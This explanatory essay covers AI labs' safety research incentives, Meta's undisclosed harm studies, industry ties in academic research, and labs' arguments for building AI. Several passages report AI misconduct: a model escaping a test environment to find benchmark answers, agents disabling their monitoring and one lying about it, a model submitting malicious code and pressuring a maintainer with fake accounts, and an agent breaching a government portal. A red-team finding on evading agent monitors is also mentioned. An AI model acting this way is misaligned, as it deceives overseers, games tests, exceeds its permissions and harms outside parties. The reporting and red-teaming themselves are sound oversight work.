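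Ren and colleagues also give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of BBQ, a test for social bias, as a measure of safety. The text supplies the answers to the questions in that part, so they mostly test reading, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. BBQ's creators included them for comparison with questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, where a biased model may fall back on a stereotype.

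A high correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. Some gains on the benchmark can still be real. If a lab applies a new technique to one model and its truthfulness rises while its mathematical ability stays the same, the technique has probably worked. Ren and colleagues accept such comparisons but warn that researchers tend to abandon them once a benchmark becomes popular.

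The low correlations are uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so the figure for Discrim-Eval is compatible with no relation. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and some benchmarks that now track capabilities may once have measured something separate from them.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the word "safety" can lend respectability to systems that work as intended and still harm people, such as software that sets discriminatory insurance premiums. Correlations would not reveal when the word misleads in this way.

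### What AI companies publish about safety

Delaney and colleagues studied which kinds of safety research companies choose to do, using the 80 papers they found on developing AI safely that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in one category and considered how such work would benefit a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models.

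| Kind of research | Papers | Main benefit or drawback for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability: working out how models reason internally | 19 | Indirect: better understanding of models, easier hiring |
| Robustness: coping with unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous properties | 9 | Evidence to show customers and regulators |
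| Power-seeking: stopping AI from gathering power or resources | 3 | May make models less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable models |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some help with privacy law |
| Model organisms: building misbehaving models to study them | 1 | May cause alarm or invite regulation |
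| Multi-agent safety: risks when AI systems interact | 0 | Some, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control: limiting the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Could allow the use of less trusted models |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected without outside money. Research on model organisms also carries a legal risk, because a company that has shown how its product could be unsafe may be easier to sue for negligence. Social media companies have a similar reason to avoid studying harm among their users.

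Commercial incentives explain only part of the pattern. Interpretability has no quick commercial benefit, yet it ranks second, largely because of Anthropic, whose history and values may matter more than its business. Honesty would be valuable to any company that sells chatbots, yet it accounts for only three papers. Perhaps companies do more honesty research than they publish, to avoid helping competitors. The method also missed some research on multi-agent safety at Google DeepMind, so a zero in the table doesn't mean nobody was working on the problem.

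The count ends in July 2024, and companies have since published more work in the neglected categories. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic described a model it had trained to have a hidden objective so that teams of researchers could practise finding that objective. The study shows that a company will sometimes fund research that could make its products look dangerous, though one study doesn't refute the forecast.

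### Safety that sells and safety that costs sales

An optimist can welcome the overlap between safety and product development. If a safety method earns money, a company will keep paying for it even if its managers care little about safety, and competitors will copy it. If RLHF had made chatbots less helpful, careless companies would probably have skipped it. Hospitals and carmakers will likewise pay for more robust systems, which fail less often.

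A pessimist worries about safety measures that no customer wants to pay for. For example, an AI system that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, so limits meant to prevent power-seeking could make it worse at the job. A system with mathematical guarantees of safety might also be less capable at first. If only one company accepts these drawbacks, it may lose customers to the others. The pessimist can also argue that when safety features do attract customers, the company earns more money for making its models more capable.

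Both views can be right because they concern different projects. Together they suggest that governments and charities should leave most work on methods like RLHF to companies and fund what companies neglect. The British government, for example, has put £59 million into research on AI with guarantees of safety. Delaney and colleagues think others should also fund evaluations, however much work companies do on them, because companies have good reasons to develop evaluations but also a reason to make them easy to pass.

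### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Companies rarely disclose the drawbacks of a safety measure, but Moonshot AI, a lab in Beijing, disclosed one in October 2026 as it prepared to release the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyberattack-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding. It said it did not want to release open weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

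Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the cuts, further training would have raised that score by about 57 points, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that gain. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that dangerous abilities grow with general ones.

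Removing the material seems to have reduced the model's ordinary programming ability only slightly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The version without the cuts might have scored higher, but the released model is clearly competitive. Security firms are probably the customers with the most reason to mind, because they look for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Moonshot gave up some capability, but nobody has shown how much income it lost, if any.

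The benefit to the public is also smaller than 9.5 points, because attackers could use a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test. If Moonshot had released the stronger version, the best score available to attackers would have risen from at least 85.7% to 90.5%. By this measure, the cuts kept at most 4.8 points of hacking ability from attackers.

The cuts didn't make the model harmless either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In July, its joint assessment with its American counterpart, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), placed Kimi K3 well below the leading models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's June models, on three new ranges. No open-weight model had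 reached that level before. Moonshot's stated aim was modest enough to be consistent with this result, since Mythos 5 was no longer the most capable model.

Removing the data still has one advantage over safeguards that people who download the weights can leave out, because anyone who wants the model to have the missing knowledge must teach it. Delaney and colleagues had doubted that removing data would work well, because a model can infer much of what is missing and may lose general ability. Moonshot's results support the doubt about inference more than the doubt about general ability.

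Moonshot may have had motives besides safety. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, and Kimi K3 had attracted scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Still, Moonshot's decision shows that a company can be willing to accept a measurable loss of capability. It is much less clear what companies would do if the loss were large or if no government were watching.

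### Weighing safety gained against time lost

We can judge a project by comparing how much it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe with how much sooner it makes dangerous systems arrive. Suppose that other research, new laws and better security together reduce that chance by 0.02 percentage points for each week before those systems arrive, or about one point a year. If a project reduces the chance by *g* points but brings the systems forward by *w* weeks, its net benefit is *g* − 0.02*w* percentage points.

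| Project | Safety gained (points) | Weeks lost | Cost of lost weeks (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the product a little | 0.10 | 2 | 0.04 | +0.06 |
| Helps the product so much that it starts a race | 0.10 | 12 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Does nothing for the product | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |

These figures are invented, but 2 weeks is within the range Christiano gave for the effect of ChatGPT's release, and 12 weeks is within the range the commenter gave. The first two projects are equally good as safety research, and they break even at five weeks. The third does less for safety than either but is better overall than the second. However, a company has the least commercial reason to fund it.

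The gain should count only safety that would not have come about anyway. If another lab would have developed the first project's method later, but early enough to provide 70% of the benefit, *g* falls from 0.10 to 0.03 and the project becomes slightly harmful, with a net effect of −0.01. The lost weeks need a similar correction. If Christiano is right that faster progress now means slower progress later, some of the lost time is regained. If half of the second project's 12 weeks were regained, its net effect would improve from −0.14 to −0.02.

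## Companies studying the harm done by their own products

A company can usually learn more than anyone else about the harm its product does. Meta can see how long each teenager scrolls at night and can test a change on millions of accounts, while outside researchers mostly depend on surveys and whatever data the company agrees to share. But Meta also has the most to lose from a bad result, so the ties of control and knowledge matter a great deal for this kind of research.

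### Project Mercury

Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that Meta began a research project called Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social life. In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a deactivation study, in which people stop using a platform for a while and report how they feel. According to internal documents, people who left Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

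The public learned of this only in November 2025, from a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that were suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, as Insurance Journal reported, Meta did not publish the result, called off further work and concluded internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A staff researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Firstpost quotes another employee asking whether, if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet.

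Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, and that this did not show how Facebook affects its users. Researchers call this kind of improvement an expectation effect. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing whether they are taking the drug, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit.

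The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to studies that outsiders have published. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. So researchers outside Meta could also discover this kind of effect. The finding quoted from Mercury also doesn't include the size of the effect, and it concerns Facebook, while the debate about children is mostly about Instagram.

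Still, a flawed method is a reason to publish a result with a warning or to run a better study. Meta could have recruited volunteers, sent half of them fewer notifications without telling them which half they were in, and compared how the two groups felt. It had the means to do this, since in 2012 Facebook had altered the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 users saw, without telling them. The outcry when it published the results in 2014 may have made later managers wary.

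Meta would probably also have worried less about expectation effects if people had felt worse without Facebook. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists published studies in which Meta's researchers credited Facebook with helping people to grieve, live longer and vote. Each of those studies may be right, but someone who reads only favourable studies will misjudge the overall balance of benefits and harms.

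The school districts allege that Meta misled Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury alone may not contradict that statement, because a study of people who leave Facebook does not necessarily measure harm to teenage girls. After a hearing in January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to decide one school district's case in the companies' favour without a trial. The judge thought a jury should hear the claims, but did not rule on whether they were true.

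### Other findings Meta kept to itself

The districts' filing, Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), describes several other studies that Meta allegedly never disclosed. In one, Meta asked 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries how much control they felt over their use of Facebook and Instagram. Nearly 40% of the teenagers scored low on paying attention to their use of Instagram, and 20% scored low on their ability to manage it. People with low scores reported roughly 17% to 25% more interference with work, school or relationships. The survey cannot show that Instagram caused the interference, because people whose lives are going badly may also use the app less deliberately.

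Lawyers chose these documents to win a case, and Meta says they cherry-picked the quotations. An outsider can't judge the research programme fairly without also seeing the studies the lawyers left out, which only Meta can supply.

A comparison in the filing shows how much it matters which figure a company publishes. Meta's public reports estimated that at most 0.05% of views on its platform were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. But in an internal survey of nearly 250,000 users in 2021, 6.7% reported seeing self-harm, or threats of it, in the past week. The survey counted users rather than views, so both figures could be accurate, though the lawyers treat the gap as a sign of deception. If one view in 2,000 breaks the rules and such posts are spread evenly, someone who looks at 139 posts in a week has a 6.7% chance of seeing at least one. A parent would still have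 learned much more from the survey figure, which Meta kept private.

### The 2026 trials and the case for secrecy

In the summer of 2026, juries in Tennessee and in Oakland, California, heard Meta's current and former staff describe what the company knew. Tennessee's attorney general told jurors that Meta had studied its users systematically but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). A Meta safety executive said she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but knew of no evidence for anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360, *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). A former Facebook safety executive had already testified that Meta's definition of problematic use was deficient and lacked data (Law360, *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*). If he was right, the lack of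 evidence for addiction offers little reassurance, because Meta decides which data to collect.

Former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar told a jury in Oakland that Instagram's attitude to children under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell" (ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026)). Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety. A former Meta data scientist also testified about Instagram's reminder to take a break, which only two teenagers in a thousand used. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, the data scientist said Meta rejected a proposal to switch the reminder on by default because of the company's core metrics. The company apparently knew how few teenagers used the reminder and had an obvious remedy, but managers chose not to use it.

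Both trials ended in settlements that August, so neither jury reached a verdict. Hall (2026) reported that internal Meta documents were at the centre of the Tennessee case.

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should keep its user research private. He said he had seen during a famous leak how such research can be "misinterpreted and misrepresented".

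In 2021 a former Meta employee, Frances Haugen, leaked thousands of internal documents, and newspapers around the world repeated a line from one slide saying that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Another document, which the school districts' lawyers also quote, is more precise, saying that 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta replied at the time that on 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

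But secrecy made the misreading more likely. Journalists had slides without the underlying data, and independent researchers could not check either the slides or Meta's reply. If Meta had published the whole study first, critics would have found it harder to quote one line out of context. Almost any company could also use the analyst's argument to justify not publishing bad news. Drug companies run the same risk, yet American law requires them to post the results of many clinical trials on a public register.

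The argument is more persuasive as a warning that companies may stop studying the harm they do if the findings bring them bad publicity. Haugen's documents hurt Meta, while a rival that had never studied teenagers had no such research to leak. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data on subjects such as children's use of virtual reality. Meta said that any deletion of such data would have been to protect minors' privacy. One solution is to require every large platform to do similar research, so that no company gains by avoiding it.

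### Company ties in academic journals

Academic research should be a check on what companies say about themselves, but many academics have ties to the companies too. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked there, or written papers with the companies' staff. They counted an article as tied if at least one author had such a connection within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three to five years.

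| What they measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Articles that declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Articles in which a reader could identify a tie anywhere in the text | 20% |
| Articles with a tie that the authors should have disclosed | 49% |
| Articles whose academic editor had a tie | 35% |
| Named peer reviewers with a tie | 30% |
| Articles with a tie through an author, editor or reviewer (estimate) | 80% |

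Authors declared no competing interests in 227 of the articles, but 42% of those articles had a tie. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but almost all who had written six or more of these articles did, which makes it hard for an editor to find an experienced reviewer without one.

The last estimate is rougher than the others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a tie through an author or editor in 194 articles. For the rest, they assumed each article had two anonymous reviewers. They estimated the chance of a tie from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, and such reviewers may not be typical.

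They also sorted the articles into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves affect what spreads. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that puts the responsibility on users. But ties were about average in research on mental health, so the pattern does not extend to the topic at issue in the child-safety trials.

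Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured researchers' ties to companies but did not test whether tied researchers reach conclusions more favorable to those companies. They counted an author as tied whether that person had once written a paper with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated subject or had been funded by Meta for years. They also cannot tell whether money changes what scientists study or whether companies support scientists who already share their interests. Their sample covers only prestigious journals.

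But they probably missed many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that the public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They also kept their dataset private to protect the people in it, which makes the results harder to check.

Medicine has better evidence on whether funding affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. If 50 of 100 independent studies were favourable, we would expect about 64 of 100 company-funded ones to be. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Companies may fund trials of the products most likely to succeed, but they can also choose a weak rival treatment for comparison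 or leave bad results unpublished. Nobody has measured a similar figure for social media. The medical evidence is a good reason to want company ties disclosed, but not to dismiss every study that has them.

### The 2020 election studies

Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election gave outsiders far more power than most company research does. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a group of 17 academics who took no pay from Meta, although it funded the research. The academics registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the analysis and wording of the papers. Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds, but its staff handled the raw data.

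In *Independence by permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, a professor invited to observe the project, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the arrangement as a model. Meta had set much of the agenda, and the academics relied on its staff to explain what data existed. They were independent only because Meta allowed it, and another company, or Meta in a future project, could refuse.

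In an experiment on Facebook from September to December 2020, some users saw posts in chronological order, while a control group kept the usual feed, which is ordered by an algorithm. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported that the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation over three months and that it showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. But after the November election, Meta had made emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of fraud. Bagchi and colleagues showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. Readers of the 2023 study could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

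Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They had assigned users to the groups at random, so their comparison remains valid for the feed people had in those months. It is a much less reliable guide to the feed in an ordinary month. The academics controlled the analysis, but Meta could change the product during the experiment.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also raise a concern about the threshold for statistical significance. In the project's deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.015, below the usual limit of 0.05. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. Meta's own research on Facebook's benefits for well-being had used a limit of 0.1, which even the corrected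 figure would have met. The correction is good practice, because a team that tests many outcomes will find some significant results by chance. If there was any unfairness, it was in applying a looser standard to results favorable to Facebook.

The same experiment is the best reason to think that outside control makes a difference. In 2025 Allcott and colleagues, including Meta researchers, reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks were slightly happier and less anxious and depressed than people who left for only one. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For Instagram it was 0.04. Meta had shelved Project Mercury, which found an effect in the same direction, but it could not block publication of the 2025 results.

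### What AI labs study and what they disclose

AI labs publish a great deal of safety research, but little of it concerns what happens to people after a model's release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, and found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, or 6% of the universities' output. They divided credit for joint papers according to the number of authors from each institution.

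| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some papers fit two subjects. Accuracy is the only large subject on which companies publish nearly as much as universities, and it is the problem that paying customers complain about most directly. Excluding accuracy, the share falls to about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

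These keyword counts are only a rough guide. A paper about a hospital chatbot counts even if it has nothing to do with harm, and only about a quarter of the medical papers were classed as safety or reliability research. A paper that describes a harm in unusual words would not count. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which labs describe the testing of a new model.

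Companies were just beginning to publish more on the subject when the count ends. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released the results of a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse, but OpenAI published it, while Meta fought in court over documents that contained similar numbers.

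In 2026 the labs went further and published reports of misconduct by their own models. By mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI probably would not have volunteered this if it cared only about its image.

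Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a July test by Britain's AISI. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, since AISI ran the test and published its own account, but it could have said much less.

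OpenAI was slower when the affected party was outside the company. In June 2026 one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay mattered because the government could not look for damage or warn the people affected until it knew about the breach.

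Published incidents also do not show how often misconduct occurs. Nineteen cases could be nearly all that occurred or a small selection, and without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether misconduct is becoming rarer. The labs have also been most open about models that disobey, a problem their researchers already study. They have published less about harm from models that work as intended, such as a companion chatbot that a lonely teenager cannot stop using.

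### Loosening the company's hold on knowledge

Several rules could make outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill. The simplest is to enforce academic journals' existing disclosure requirements, which authors often ignore. For AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, and even if it had, California would have heard about it before Australia did.

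A right to data would help researchers find harms that a company has not looked for. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can demand internal data from very large platforms to study risks such as harm to mental health. National regulators decide who qualifies, and applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. This fixes much of what Wagner objected to in the election studies, because Meta no longer chooses who studies it. Platforms can still resist, and in December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers will also depend on the platform to explain its data, at least at first.

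Strauss and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Academics would see limited samples of how people use a model, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that share data in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. This might ease the Meta analyst's worry that honest research only helps the company's critics, but it could also make it harder for injured users to get compensation. People's conversations with chatbots are also extremely private, so researchers would often get less detail than they want.

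Outside testing can produce quick results. In 2026, two researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to escape notice. They also discovered that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. However, OpenAI had invited the testers, and a company with more to hide might not have done so.

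Employees are often the only people who know that a study exists, so protecting them matters even where the other rules work well. Without Haugen and Béjar, the public would know much less about Instagram. Speaking up can be risky. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google dismissed the AI researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of language models, though Google said she had resigned. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. California's law now protects some AI employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to manage safety incidents, and mainly when the danger is catastrophic. A data scientist who finds that a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

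## The argument that a lab must sell AI to make AI safe

AI labs usually defend building powerful AI as the lesser evil. They say it might be better if nobody were racing to build it, but others will build it anyway, and the world is safer with a careful lab among them. They rarely claim that their safety research makes up for the harm their models might do.

### How the labs put it

The idea predates today's chatbots. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They launched OpenAI that December. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that advocacy would not be enough, so the organisation itself had to be at the cutting edge. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff.

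Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published the fullest version of the argument. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls the need to study the most advanced systems "a major reason Anthropic exists". Anthropic acknowledges that its research might speed up dangerous technology, but says a lab that is too cautious will only ever study systems far behind the best. It has since called its position "a calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the front if powerful AI is coming regardless. The forum commenter kouteiheika, who quotes that passage, thinks the real danger is that the rich and powerful will keep the technology to themselves.

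Step by step, the argument is this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one lab does.
2. Making it safe requires research on the most capable models.
3. Only a company that sells AI can pay for such models.
4. A careful lab at the front improves the outcome.
5. That lab will slow down or stop when safety requires it.
6. Therefore a careful lab may build and sell powerful AI.

The third premise does not appear in *Core views*. Anthropic wrote there that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which suggests that a government could have paid for it. OpenAI's explanation of its for-profit arm comes closer to stating that premise. Someone who rejects the second and third premises could still accept the conclusion because they think a careful lab sets an example for its rivals.

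In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses incentives. The founders, funders and employees of such a company will be under great pressure to go faster, and Matuschak thinks a company that promises to resist that pressure needs to explain how.

### Would powerful AI arrive anyway?

Anthropic's own experience is a test of the first premise. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began without Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, by which time, it explained, the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first and delayed the race by a few months at most.

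The premise that others will build powerful AI anyway is even easier to defend now that there are more competitors. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model, Mythos 5, in some of AISI's hacking tests. If Anthropic had never built Mythos 5, attackers would still have had a comparable tool by the end of the year.

But the premise is about what happens if one lab stops. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if all the leading labs stopped, because followers learn from leaders, as David Baker's laboratory did from DeepMind. Moonshot might also have taken much longer if nobody had shown what was possible.

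Even if powerful AI is coming anyway, a lab can also affect how soon it arrives. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus outperformed its rivals on most common benchmarks. A company that does this gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so it cannot treat their speed as independent of its own actions.

### Who needs the best models, and who can pay for them

Anthropic gives several reasons for studying the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems that are nearly as capable as people. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, do not work on small models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Evidence that large models are dangerous has to come from large models. Anthropic adds that access through a paid service is not enough, because researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it.

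These are good reasons, though they support a weaker conclusion than they did in 2023. Anyone with enough computing power can now look inside Kimi K3.1 Pro and retrain it, so outsiders can do much of this research on models perhaps six months behind the best ones. Six months is a long time in this field, and downloading the weights doesn't let anyone study how the developer trained them. But developers sometimes give outsiders more access, as OpenAI did for the testers of its monitoring system. Safety researchers need access to the best models, which doesn't mean they have to work for the companies that sell them.

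Such models have become much more expensive to build. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab that promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, so investors will fund a lab with no product, though presumably because they expect one eventually. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public.

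No charity could match that spending. A rich government could, and it would not need to match all of it, because much of the money goes on serving customers, which a research institute would not have to do. The third premise is therefore true only as long as no government chooses to pay.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Selling AI brings in resources, but the company still has to give them to its safety researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how to control superintelligence and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

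Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, it would have been less generous than it sounds. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and AI companies' computing power grows very fast. If it triples every year, 20% of the 2023 amount is less than 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to 20%, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Leike's post with later resignations.

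One broken promise does not show that every lab underfunds its safety teams, and even a small share of a big company's budget can be a lot of money. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. One percent of that is $680 million, several times what the British government has put into AI with safety guarantees. But OpenAI publicly promised a specific figure, and nobody outside the company could make it keep that promise.

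### The promise to stop

The fifth premise separates the labs' argument from an ordinary excuse for doing business. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it would soon commit to building models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It also considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. It said its role would then be to warn others, and that it should act as though this scenario might be real until it had good evidence otherwise.

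In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists this change among the gaps between the company's warnings and its conduct. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety plans and regular risk reports, and says it will at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

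Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors continued. Anthropic also said that telling when a model crosses a dangerous threshold had been harder than expected, that governments had not followed with rules of their own, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

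Kaplan's reason follows from the rest of the argument. If others will build powerful AI anyway, and having a careful lab at the front makes things better, then that lab would make things worse by stopping. The first and fourth premises therefore undermine the fifth. The more firmly a lab believes that its presence helps, the harder it will be for the lab to name a situation in which it should stop while others continue.

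The new condition may also rarely apply. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. With a lead that short, a promise to delay only when ahead would commit the lab to very little.

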